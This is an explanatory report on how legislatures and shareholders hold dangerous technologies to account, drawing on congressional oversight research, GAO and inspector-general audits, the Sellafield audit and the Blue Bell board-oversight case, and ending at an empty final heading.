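# Legislative oversight and shareholder governance as ways to hold risky technology to account

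## What does it mean to hold a dangerous technology to account?

Holding a dangerous technology to account means that the people who run it must answer to someone outside the operation who can penalize them for running it badly. Managers of a government-run technology answer to a legislature through the head of their agency, while managers at a private company answer to a board of directors, the shareholders who elect the board, and the courts.

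A US government plant that machines plutonium for nuclear warheads and a US company that builds airliners can both kill people who never agreed to the risk. The head of the agency that owns the weapons plant has to explain it to committees of Congress. Congress can create agencies, design their structure and, within constitutional limits, set the terms for appointing and removing their heads (Garvey and Stiff, 2023, *Congress’s Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*). An agency has only the money that Congress gives it, according to LSU Law Center's *Congressional Supervision*, and the subcommittee that sets its budget can cut a program it dislikes. The president, whom voters can vote out, can usually dismiss the agency head.

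At the airliner company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Shareholders can ask questions at the annual meeting, vote against a director, sell their stock or sue. Members of Congress cannot fire anyone there. The people at risk also differ in their voting power. A family living downwind of the weapons plant can vote in elections even if it has never thought about the plant. A passenger on the airliner has no say in the company without owning stock, while an investor with a million ordinary shares typically has a million votes.

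### Information, judgment, consequence

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gave "accountability" a meaning that is narrower and easier to check than the loose everyday one, which is often just good behavior. An actor owes an explanation of its conduct to a forum, Bovens's term for whoever can demand one, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks the relationship into the same three steps, which this report calls information, judgment and consequence. An accountability channel is a route by which someone outside management can learn of a danger, judge the conduct behind it and impose a consequence.

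Bovens insists on the third step, the possibility of a sanction. Even if nobody ever uses it, that possibility separates being held to account from merely handing over information. By that test, a plant whose managers only post accident figures on a website is not yet accountable to anyone. The sanction can be a fine or a prison term, but a minister's resignation or a damaging television appearance also counts.

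A channel can fail at any of the three steps. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) describes a failure of information in a case unrelated to technology. In July 2019 the newsroom ProPublica exposed a three-year-old secret Facebook group in which US Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated and reported more than two years later that the agency had known of the misconduct for years before the public did, and had treated the offenders leniently. The committee already had the power to ask about such misconduct before the story ran, but it opened its investigation only afterward.

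Judgment fails when the forum has the facts but misreads them. Ban and Hill (2025) point out in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* that members of Congress have less expertise and less access to information than the agencies they oversee. A good safety record can mislead experts too. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention* that people often take too little care for rational reasons, and that one factor is good past experience with a poorly understood risk. A plant with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster each year has about an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and its record would then look the same as a safe plant's.

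Accountability also involves consequences. Bovens notes that audit offices can expose mismanagement and recommend repairs, but usually cannot enforce their recommendations. They depend on parliament to press the minister, who has to press the head of the agency. Ban and Hill quote Woodrow Wilson, the future president, who saw the same weakness in Congress in 1885. He wrote that committees may command, but they "cannot superintend the execution of their commands."

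A forum that wants to punish also has to decide whom. Many people contribute to decisions in a large organization, often over years, and some of those responsible will have left before anything goes wrong. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can avoid it by punishing the organization as a whole, but public bodies are better protected from this than companies. Most Western countries accept that a corporate body can be liable in civil and even criminal law, but when Bovens wrote, most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability.

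### Principals and agents

Much of this difficulty comes from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent, who may want different things. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does because, as Magazinnik notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, watching is impossible or costs too much. For example, a homeowner who hires a roofer can see the roof from the street but may not learn whether it leaks until it rains.

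In a democracy, voters are the principals and public officials are their agents. Voters delegate to legislators, who in a parliamentary system delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Everyone in the middle is an agent to those above and a principal to those below. (In the United States, voters also choose the president, so agencies answer to both the president and Congress.) A company has a similar chain of delegation, from shareholders to directors to the chief executive to the plant manager. In both, the people at the bottom are the first to learn of a problem such as a cracked pipe, and often the person who knows about it would be blamed for it. The information then has to be passed up through several people who each have some reason to withhold it.

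Voters and shareholders, at the top of the chain of accountability, have little reason to monitor the people who act for them. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, observe that when one voter studies what officials are doing, all the other voters can benefit without doing the work. Most therefore leave it to somebody else. The owner of a hundred shares in a large company is in much the same position.

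Making officials' actions more visible does not always help. Cameron and Gordon explain that when voters can see what a politician does but will not see the results for a long time, the politician may do what is popular despite knowing it is useless or even harmful. Safety spending fares badly under these conditions because its cost appears in this year's budget or this quarter's profits, while its benefit is an accident that does not happen.

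The theory also does not assume that the principal cares about safety. Voters may want the warheads or the jobs at the plant, and shareholders may want the dividend. A manager who cuts corners on safety to deliver these things could be serving the principal faithfully, in which case better oversight by that principal would not protect the people who live nearby.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

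Legislative oversight is the review of executive agencies by a legislature, its committees and the bodies that report to it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, divided it into two styles. In police-patrol oversight, legislators and their staff inspect agencies routinely and on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and step in when somebody does.

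McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be reelected will prefer alarms to routine monitoring, because other people do the work of finding problems and the problems that surface are the ones constituents care about. Congress may therefore be overseeing its agencies even when it seems to be doing nothing, and officials may behave better to avoid setting off an alarm. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that answering an alarm gets a legislator into the headlines, while routine monitoring takes time and wins few votes.

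The argument depends on the people who are supposed to raise the alarm, whom Cameron and Gordon call sentinels. Sentinels have their own interests. Students complain about grades that are too low, not too high, and an agency's clients likewise protest when officials refuse a benefit but not when officials grant one by mistake. A sentinel with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. Cameron and Gordon, writing about elections, add that a political challenger's alarm informs voters only if they can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake.

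Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, works less well for dangerous technologies. It suits harms that people notice, such as a missing pension check. Radiation has no smell, and a cancer it causes may appear twenty years after exposure. At a secret weapons site, few outsiders know enough to complain, and the workers who do know could lose their jobs for complaining. A rare catastrophe may prompt no complaints until it happens. If so, routine patrols ought to matter more for these technologies than for most of what governments do, but legislators have less reason to choose patrols than fire alarms.

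There may be more patrolling than this suggests. Selin and Moore studied two congressional committees from 1999 to 2021, looking beyond hearings to written staff reviews and work the committees obtained from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They concluded that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. One committee staffer told them that people always ask for a hearing without understanding how much work it takes, and that the staff would look into a problem without one.

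Both styles exist in companies too. Directors who review safety reports every quarter are on patrol, while shareholders who sue after reading about an explosion in the newspaper are responding to an alarm.

### Four dates and a lead time

Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature, since people answer for what they have already done. But it can still come before an accident, because an auditor can fault managers for skipping an inspection before the uninspected part breaks. Managers who expect an audit may also be less likely to skip the inspection.

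Judging whether a channel caught a danger early requires four dates: when insiders first knew of the danger, when someone using the channel first raised it on record, when the harm occurred, and when someone corrected the fault. Lead time runs from the second date to the third, and it is negative if the channel produced nothing until after the harm. A statement counts as raising the danger only if it is specific. A remark that a plant has a "poor safety culture" does not count, because it fits nearly every plant that has had an accident and many that have not.

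Suppose that in March 2010 engineers at a state chemical plant write a memo about a corroded relief valve. In June 2012 an audit report to the legislature describes the valve. In December 2014 the valve fails and two workers die, and in June 2015 the plant installs a new one. The lead time is 30 months, so the legislature had the information in time to use it, but nothing followed from it. The audit report came 27 months after the engineers' memo, and the repair came three years after the audit and six months after the deaths. If a private company had owned the plant, and the first outsiders to raise the valve on record had been shareholders who sued in March 2015, the lead time would have been minus three months.

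So a long lead time is not a success in itself. It shows that a warning was available, and the fourth date shows whether anyone used it. If the legislature had forced the plant to replace the valve in 2013, nobody would have died, so there would be no third date and no way to calculate the lead time. The dates can also be imprecise. Contaminated groundwater does harm over a period rather than on a single day, and the date on which insiders knew depends on which insiders you count.

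### Why famous disasters mislead

The missing third date points to a larger problem, which is that disasters are a biased sample. When an auditor or a director catches a fault early and the plant repairs it, the event gets little attention beyond a paragraph in an old report or a line in the minutes. A list of well-known accidents is therefore mostly a list of oversight failures, and it will make any channel of oversight look worse than it is.

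The bias may affect the two channels unequally. GAO publishes most of its reports, while boards keep their minutes private unless a lawsuit forces their release. Early catches are therefore easier to find in government programs than in companies, and a comparison that ignores this will make the legislature look better than it should. Hindsight distorts the first date too. After an accident, investigators usually find a memo in which someone predicted it. Plants that had no accident probably have similar memos in their files, but nobody has looked for them.

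One remedy is to study agencies or plants whether or not they had a scandal. Ban and Hill did this for improper payments, which are payments that federal agencies should not have made or made in the wrong amount. These came to $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. They compared each agency's error rate before and after Congress held hearings on improper payments. The rate fell only slightly in the years after a hearing. The average effect was about a tenth of the 1 percent annual drop that the White House budget office had counted as a success in one program. Across the programs with estimates, the average error rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021.

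The recorded rate of payment errors tended to rise in the year of the hearing. Ban and Hill think this was probably because officials had started to look harder and were finding errors that had been there all along. Similarly, a closely inspected plant may report more faults than a neglected one and still be safer. Payment errors are very different from reactor accidents, but they can be counted in dollars, and both parties in Congress already wanted fewer of them. If hearings achieve this little on such a problem, it is hard to be confident that they achieve more on hazards that are harder to measure.

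### Where the two channels overlap

The contrast between the weapons plant and the airliner company is clearer than in most real cases. Private contractors run the US government's nuclear weapons plants. Such a plant is still part of a state program, meaning a technology effort that public money funds and a government agency directs, whoever does the work. But the contractor has its own board and often shareholders, so its managers answer to both the company and the government. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which each forum asks for different information and applies a different standard. For example, a contractor's directors may ask whether the plant is earning its fee, while a congressional committee asks about leaks.

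The other mixed form is the private company with a government regulator. Congress oversees the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, but does not direct the companies that make them. Members of Congress can also investigate an industry directly. Selin and Moore count this as oversight even when no agency official testifies, because the investigation may show that an agency has no legal authority to act. Their example is artificial intelligence, where congressional inquiries had focused on cybersecurity and defense risks and had included calls for federal regulation. In such cases, a legislator may be the first to point out a danger inside a private company but has no power to dismiss the people who run it.

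## How does a legislature watch a program the state runs?

Congress decides whether a federal program exists, funds it each year and can question its managers under oath. It also employs auditors to inspect it. But the auditors and inspectors who see the most of the program's facilities can only give advice, and the committees that control its money seldom visit them.

### Laws and money

Congress usually acts on a program twice. An authorization act creates the program and sets its rules, which can include a required safety test or a yearly report. An appropriations act then supplies the money, usually for one year, and can attach conditions to it. These conditions are the closest Congress comes to being able to stop a program directly. For example, Congress might forbid the energy secretary to spend anything on restarting a reactor until an outside panel has approved the repairs. Officials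 who spend the money anyway risk discipline and, if they do it knowingly, prosecution.

Much of the detail is in the report that a committee publishes alongside its bill. A committee may use this "report language", for example, to direct an agency to inspect its storage tanks and report back in 90 days. Report language is not law, but agencies rarely ignore it, because the same subcommittee will write next year's budget.

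Appropriators see little of a program firsthand and work mainly from the agency's budget request, which agency leaders and the White House have already edited. If a plant manager asks for a new ventilation system and headquarters removes the request, Congress may never learn of it. The process is also slow. An agency starts planning its budget more than a year before the money arrives, and Congress often misses the October 1 deadline. It then passes a stopgap bill that holds programs at the previous year's funding level and generally bars new projects, so an unrelated dispute can delay a repair for months.

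### Hearings and subpoenas

A committee can call a hearing within days of an accident, though preparing one usually takes months. A former congressional and White House staffer told Selin and Moore that hearings "aren't really about oversight, they're about politics." Committees get most of their information through quiet negotiation, and agencies usually hand over what a committee asks for.

When an agency refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Enforcing it is harder, because although the House or Senate can hold a witness in contempt, the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. The alternative is to sue. A House committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Donald McGahn in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after the president he served had left office.

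Hearings seem to have some effect. Feinstein (2017), in *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence*, reports that problems were about a fifth less likely to recur if a committee had discussed them at a hearing. But Feinstein also found that committees look more often at agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation, and that agencies designed to be independent of the president tend to be more independent of Congress too. A legislature that shields a safety agency from White House pressure may therefore watch it less.

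### GAO and the inspectors general

Most GAO audits begin with a letter from a committee's chair or its senior minority member, or with a law that orders a study. GAO agrees on the questions with the committee's staff and notifies the agency. Its auditors then read records, visit sites and interview the people who do the work. They send the agency a draft, give it a few weeks to comment, and publish its reply with the final report. The process often takes about a year. GAO has a legal right to most agency records and can sue for them. Once the report is out, the agency head has 180 days to tell Congress what the agency is doing about the recommendations.

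The Inspector General Act of 1978 put a second group of auditors inside the agencies. An inspector general audits and investigates an agency and reports to its head and to Congress. The office can subpoena documents from contractors, and it takes complaints from employees, so an engineer at a secret plant can report a hazard without finding a member of Congress who is allowed to hear about it. The office normally reports to Congress twice a year. If it finds an especially serious problem, it must tell the agency head at once, and the head has seven days to pass the report to Congress.

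GAO has its own inspector general, under a separate law from 2008. In its *Spring Semiannual Report* (2026), that office was still seeking a minimum budget for fiscal year 2027 to protect its independence, and GAO's leaders supported the request. Any internal watchdog faces the same risk, because the people it investigates may be able to influence its budget.

GAO and inspectors general recommend changes and publish whether agencies make them, but they can't order them. By January 2026, agencies had carried out 77 percent of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, according to the news site Legis1. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* separately reports that, by March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully dealt with 72 percent of the 2,148 items in GAO's reports on duplicated programs since 2011.

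That is a good record for nonbinding advice. But five years is a long time to wait for a new relief valve, and the rate counts a corrected form the same as a rebuilt pressure vessel. The average also hides the slowest cases. According to Legis1, NASA had 46 recommendations open in August 2026 and had made no progress in the previous year on four that GAO had marked as priorities. Congress is no better at taking GAO's advice. Nearly a quarter of the more than 1,150 recommendations that GAO has addressed to Congress since 2000 were still unresolved in April 2026, according to FedManager's *GAO*.

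GAO also measures its work in money, and its *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports $62.7 billion in financial benefits for the year. An audit that prevents an explosion adds little to such a total, because nobody knows what the explosion would have cost or whether it would have happened.

### Safety boards and civilian control

Congress has set up small permanent boards of specialists for a few hazards. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board watches the nuclear weapons plants, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel watches NASA. These boards come closest to the police patrol that McCubbins and Schwartz described, because the same experts return to the same sites year after year. They can spot a technical fault that a general auditor would miss and raise it without waiting for a committee to ask, but they too can only advise.

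Military programs are also under civilian control. The president, a civilian, commands the armed forces, and a civilian secretary runs the Defense Department. Congress raises the forces and can fund the army for no more than two years at a time, and the Senate confirms senior officers. A civilian agency has been in charge of making the country's nuclear warheads since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

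Civilian control settles who gives the orders, but civilians still learn of most hazards from the officers they command. The strength of civilian control is that leaders can punish failures quickly. In August 2007, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were aboard. In June 2008, after it emerged that the Air Force had also shipped missile parts to Taiwan by mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, neither of whom a congressional committee could have dismissed.

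### One audit from start to finish

A recent British audit of the Sellafield nuclear site can be followed from start to finish. Sellafield, on the coast of northwest England, once made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. It now stores all the country's civil plutonium, along with waste in buildings that date back to the 1940s. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, owns the company that runs the site. The authority took direct control in 2016, after costs and delays had grown under private contractors.

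The most hazardous building is the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, which holds radioactive metal stripped from old reactor fuel and has been leaking into the ground since 2018. The leak was public knowledge before the audit began. The Guardian had reported growing fears about it in 2023, according to e-mc2.gr's *Sellafield nuclear clean-up too slow and too costly, say MPs*.

Britain's National Audit Office, which like GAO audits the government for the legislature, announced its study of Sellafield in February 2024 (Dalton, 2024, *Sellafield / Spending Watchdog Launches Investigation Into ‘Risks and Costs’*). In its annual report, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority welcomed a "routine review". It was routine in that the auditors had already reported on Sellafield in 2012, 2015 and 2018. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of members of Parliament, takes up the auditors' reports. Its chair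 in 2013, Margaret Hodge, said that successive governments had failed for decades to deal with the waste (UK Parliament, 2013, *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*).

The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield*, published in October 2024, reported that the silo was leaking 2,100 liters of contaminated water a day and could continue to leak until at least the late 2040s, although the company and its regulators thought the risk to workers and the public was low. Emptying the silo would stop the leak. Workers had removed 23 boxes of waste in 2023–24, and the company hoped to reach 546 a year by the mid-2030s. At three of the four oldest ponds and silos, the date for removing most of the waste had slipped by 6 to 13 years since 2018.

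The auditors also found that the laboratory testing the site's waste and plutonium was over 70 years old and in extremely poor condition. The company had spent about £265 million on a replacement before pausing the project. Some of the pressure on safety came from the government, which wanted a smaller payroll. In 2021 the company had agreed with the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, to cut 2,500 jobs by 2031, without a plan that showed it could do so safely. By 2022 the company's own safety team was seriously worried about the workforce, and staff shortages were increasingly forcing buildings to shut.

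The National Audit Office recommended finding better ways to show progress, assessing the site's culture, checking whether the site still had the skills to operate safely, and considering longer-term budgets. None of the recommendations set a date for emptying the silo. The office judges whether the public gets value for its money, and leaves nuclear safety to a separate regulator.

Five months later, on March 20, 2025, the committee questioned the people in charge. Members had visited the site and seen rusting pipes. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Peattie, the authority's chief executive, admitted that Sellafield had largely missed its targets for removing waste. He argued that caution had to come first because the material was so dangerous, and declined to be very critical of managers who missed a target for that reason. Chris Kane, a member of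 the committee, replied that this could become a "get out of jail free card" for everyone down the line.

Both had a point. A crew that hurries could cause the accident everyone fears, but the longer the work takes, the more the buildings age. A committee that counts boxes may push managers to focus on the wrong risk. The argument was useful because Peattie agreed that future targets should be ranges, with their assumptions stated.

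The hearing also showed how much a committee depends on the people it is questioning. Anna Dixon, another member, asked how many non-disclosure agreements Sellafield had used. Peattie did not have the number and said that the authority tended not to use them. The committee later reported 16 in three years, according to The Irish Times' *‘Simply not good enough’: MPs concerned by ‘intolerable risks’ at Sellafield site* (2025). Euan Hutton, who runs the site, said that staff filed about 800 reports of abnormal conditions a week, of which 150 to 200 concerned safety. This is good evidence that workers report faulty equipment, but weaker evidence that they would report their boss. The chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, complained that detailed papers had reached members only the day before.

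The committee published its report on June 4. The company had once aimed to empty the leaking silo by 2046 and now expected to finish between 2054 and 2059, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns*. But the BBC's *Sellafield could leak until 2050s, MPs warn* noted that the committee also saw "signs of improvement".

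In Britain the government has to answer such a report point by point. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), published that August, it accepted all six of the committee's recommendations. What acceptance meant varied:

| What the committee asked for | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Hold the site's managers to account differently | Already done |
| Explain how the company is dealing with its deteriorating buildings and equipment | Already done, by letter |
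| Give an update on plans for plutonium testing | By June 2026 |
| Publish data on bullying and on how well staff can report concerns | By October 2026 |
| Publish the cost of cleanup under different levels of funding | By December 2026 |
| Publish medium-term targets and report on them each year | By March 2027 |

The first "already done" response rested largely on new monthly meetings that a government official had begun to chair in January 2025. The audit may have prompted that change, but the hearing could not have, because it took place two months later. The government partly disagreed with the committee on equipment, arguing that better planning of what to maintain would help more than faster maintenance crews.

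The papers listed under the Public Accounts Committee's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) show that the committee's chair wrote to the department, the authority and the company in November 2025 about the government's answer, and that all three replied in December. The process takes about three years from the start of the audit to the last deadline. By then Parliament should have targets it can check, but the silo will still be leaking.

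### Where the watching fails

The committee got much of its information from Sellafield's managers, and most oversight depends on managers in the same way. GAO's right to see records helps only if its auditors know which records to ask for. A manager can mislead overseers without lying, by answering only the question asked or by sending 300 pages the night before a hearing.

Secrecy makes oversight even harder. Only some congressional staff have clearance to read classified material, and the executive may brief only a few members on the most sensitive programs. Those members cannot discuss what they have heard.

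Congress also has few technical experts of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it for two decades. GAO shrank from more than 5,000 employees in the early 1990s to about 3,500 in 2025, and its staff have to cover everything from Medicare to missile defense.

Party loyalty can also weaken oversight. In Congress the majority party picks the committee chairs, who largely control hearings and subpoenas. When the president's party is in the majority, these chairs have little reason to embarrass the administration. The investigation of the Border Patrol's Facebook group pitted a Democratic majority against a Republican administration, and Selin and Moore describe a fight over witnesses and unredacted records. The British committee has some protection from party loyalty because its chair, by custom, comes from the opposition. In Washington, the senior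 minority member of a committee can also request a GAO audit, which is a partial substitute for an opposition chair.

### American watchdogs in 2025 and 2026

Oversight by inspectors general relies on the president to tolerate it. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, effective immediately, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each removal. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

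The notice rule gives Congress a month to object and little else. If Congress stays silent, the president can fire an inspector general who criticizes an agency the president runs. The damage may be hard to see, because the remaining inspectors can keep publishing reports while avoiding the subjects most likely to get them fired.

GAO is better protected. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and by law can be removed only by Congress. But Gene Dodaro, who had led GAO since 2008, finished his term in December 2025, and GAO entered 2026 under an acting head, Orice Williams Brown. In 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee also proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, but Congress rejected the cut that November and kept funding at about $812 million for fiscal year 2026.

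The budget fight came amid a dispute over whether the president must spend the money Congress provides. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds has to ask Congress, and may withhold them for 45 days of congressional session while it decides. In 2025 GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld money from several programs, including electric-vehicle chargers, Head Start preschools and medical research. The White House budget office disputed the findings.

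In late August 2025 the administration went further and asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so near the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. GAO considers this tactic illegal. Aid groups sued, and in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The majority thought the 1974 act probably barred the groups' suit.

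This matters for safety because appropriations are the strongest tool Congress has. If a president can decline to spend money Congress set aside to replace a leaking tank, Congress can stop a dangerous program but cannot make anyone repair it. The 1974 act does let the comptroller general sue for the release of withheld funds. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, GAO had filed only one such suit, in 1975, and had dropped it after the administration released the money.

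## How do owners and courts watch a private company?

A company's directors can demand any document and dismiss the chief executive the same day, so they have more direct power over a dangerous plant than any committee of Congress. But like a committee, they get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to watch. The shareholders who elect the directors mostly know only what the company publishes.

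### The board and its duty of oversight

A large company's board usually has about ten members, most of whom have other jobs, and may meet six or eight times a year. Committees do the detailed work. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors to oversee the accounts, but they don't require a similar committee for safety. A safety problem such as a cracked pipe gets onto the board's agenda if a manager puts it there or a director asks about it.

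Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, imposes a duty of oversight on directors. They must try in good faith to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and must heed its warnings. This is also called the Caremark duty, after *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), a case that settled without a trial. Shareholders had sued the directors of a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state laws. William Allen, who headed the state's business court, the Court of Chancery, explained what directors owe in his opinion on whether to approve the settlement. McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) call these "modest beginnings", but the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test ten years later.

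### What Blue Bell's directors never discussed

The best-known test of the duty involved Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company incorporated in Delaware, with plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. The account below comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), which drew on a shareholder's complaint and the board's minutes. The account was never tested at trial.

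From 2009 to 2013, federal and state inspectors kept finding hygiene faults. In July 2009 they saw condensation dripping from a pipe into empty ice cream cartons. In May 2010 they cited the same plant for ten violations, including another drip, and reported these to the chief executive, Paul Kruse. The company then found listeria, a bacterium that can kill frail people, in its own tests five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

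The directors met on January 29, 2014, five days after samples from the Oklahoma plant had tested positive for a second time. The minutes do not mention the results. In April the directors discussed plant operations "briefly", and in September an executive told them that a sanitation audit had gone well. They met again on February 19, 2015, six days after the company heard that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products, and did not discuss the finding.

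Blue Bell began a limited recall four days later. The board first discussed the problem on February 25, and left the response to management. In March it passed a resolution expressing support for Kruse and the staff. On April 20 the company recalled all its products. Eight people had fallen ill in Kansas and Texas, and three of them had died. Blue Bell shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

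Managers knew about the listeria in 2013. The Kansas patients fell ill between January 2014 and January 2015, before the board first discussed the danger, so the lead time is negative even if that discussion counts as raising it. The shareholder, Jack Marchand, did not sue until August 2017. Government inspectors had recorded the dripping pipe more than five years before the recall, although a drip is a much less specific warning than a positive test.

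The directors argued in court that these inspections, along with the company's safety manuals and outside audits, showed that the company had a system. Strine replied that they showed only that management had followed some standard rules, and that none of them was a system for informing the board.

### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Marchand brought a derivative suit, so any money recovered would go to Blue Bell. A shareholder who wants to bring one must first ask the board to sue, or show that too many directors are too close to the defendants to decide fairly. Blue Bell's directors held 15 votes among them. Marchand had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of those votes, but the lower court found that he had done so for only seven.

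The Supreme Court counted W.J. Rankin, the retired finance chief, as the eighth director who was not independent of Kruse. Rankin had started as an assistant to Kruse's father and stayed at the company for 28 years, and the Kruse family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. The lower court had thought him independent because he once voted against Kruse on a question of governance, but the Supreme Court reasoned that it is harder to sue a friend than to vote against him.

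Marchand also had to show that the directors breached their duty. Directors can do this by making no effort to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. In both cases the shareholder has to show bad faith. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) quotes a definition of bad faith in which the directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs." Carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do.

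Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, set aside no regular time for it and did not require managers to report on it. The company sold almost nothing but ice cream, so the court called food safety "mission critical" and let the suit proceed. The parties settled in 2020 for $60 million.

Most such claims fail much earlier. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporate law, because a court asks whether the directors tried, not whether their system worked. Strine listed several suits that judges dismissed on this ground, including one against the directors of General Motors. Defects had killed customers, but the board had a system for reporting risk. A safety committee that meets every quarter will usually satisfy the law, even if the reports it reads are misleading.

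The duty probably does more good by frightening directors than by punishing them. After Marchand, a board that never discusses its company's main hazard is taking a legal risk, and adding the subject to the agenda is easy. In 2020 a similar claim survived against the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug wholesaler. According to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Explains How AmerisourceBergen Plaintiffs' Caremark Claim Passed Pre-Suit Demand Test* (2020), these cases depend on what directors failed to do. Another claim, against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, survived the following year.

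### Getting the board's records

A shareholder needs evidence of bad faith before a court will order the company to hand over its files. Marchand avoided this requirement by using a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, which is much less than proof. Marchand obtained the minutes and built the case largely on what was missing from them.

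GAO can ask a federal agency for its records when nothing has gone wrong, but a shareholder can rarely do this with a company, because the credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing usually comes from a news report, a recall or a government investigation.

Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025 with SB 21, a law meant to limit "vexatious" demands for records, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026). Shareholders must now describe what they want in more detail, and they normally get formal papers such as minutes and board presentations. Under the new law, Marchand could still have obtained the minutes. An email in which a plant manager warned a director would be much harder to get, though a suit over an ignored warning may depend on such an email.

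The rest of SB 21 protects certain deals between a company and its own directors or controlling shareholder. A Clearway Energy shareholder challenged these protections while suing over a $117 million purchase, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the protections on February 27, 2026.

The court ruled on two questions about SB 21, which Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out. The first was whether the protections for such deals took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional powers, and the second was whether the legislature could cancel claims that already existed. Although several law firms announced that the court had upheld SB 21, it did not rule on the limits on shareholders' access to records, which matter more for safety.

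Supporters of SB 21 feared that companies would leave Delaware and take their fees with them, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state in the case. A better argument for shareholders than lost revenue is that the company pays to answer every demand for records, including those from people who are only looking for something to sue over.

### What companies must tell investors

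Listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. They must also report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or the chief executive's departure, within four business days. The list of these events has no item specifically about fatal accidents or near misses, except in mining, where Congress requires disclosure of safety violations.

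The annual report includes a section on "risk factors", the main things that could hurt the business. An oil company might write that explosions could reduce its profits. This is true of every oil company, so investors can't learn from it which refinery has a corroded pipe. The wording matters more if an explosion has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for describing security failures as a mere possibility when it already knew of one.

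Much of disclosure law depends on whether a fact is "material". The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote, and courts apply much the same test to decisions to buy or sell. For an event that may not happen, they consider both how likely it is and how large it would be.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion owns a storage tank that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of bursting each year. A burst would kill 20 neighbors and cost the company $500 million. The company's expected cost is $5 million a year, or 0.01 percent of its value. An investor could sensibly ignore a cost that small, even though the neighbors could not sensibly ignore the danger to their lives.

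Companies do not have to publish every material fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue over an omitted fact under the main antifraud rule only if the omission made something the company said misleading.

The SEC is now relying more heavily on materiality. On May 29, 2026, it proposed to repeal its climate disclosure rules and called materiality "the North Star" (SEC, 2026). *SEC's Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has also backed a "materiality overlay" on disclosure rules more generally. Supporters argue that a financial regulator should stay within its competence. *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (Goodwin, 2026) quotes the argument that Congress knows how to order other disclosures if it wants them. Congress has done so for mining, as the mining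 rule shows, but not for most other industries, so their filings can omit a hazard that mainly threatens outsiders.

### Suing and selling

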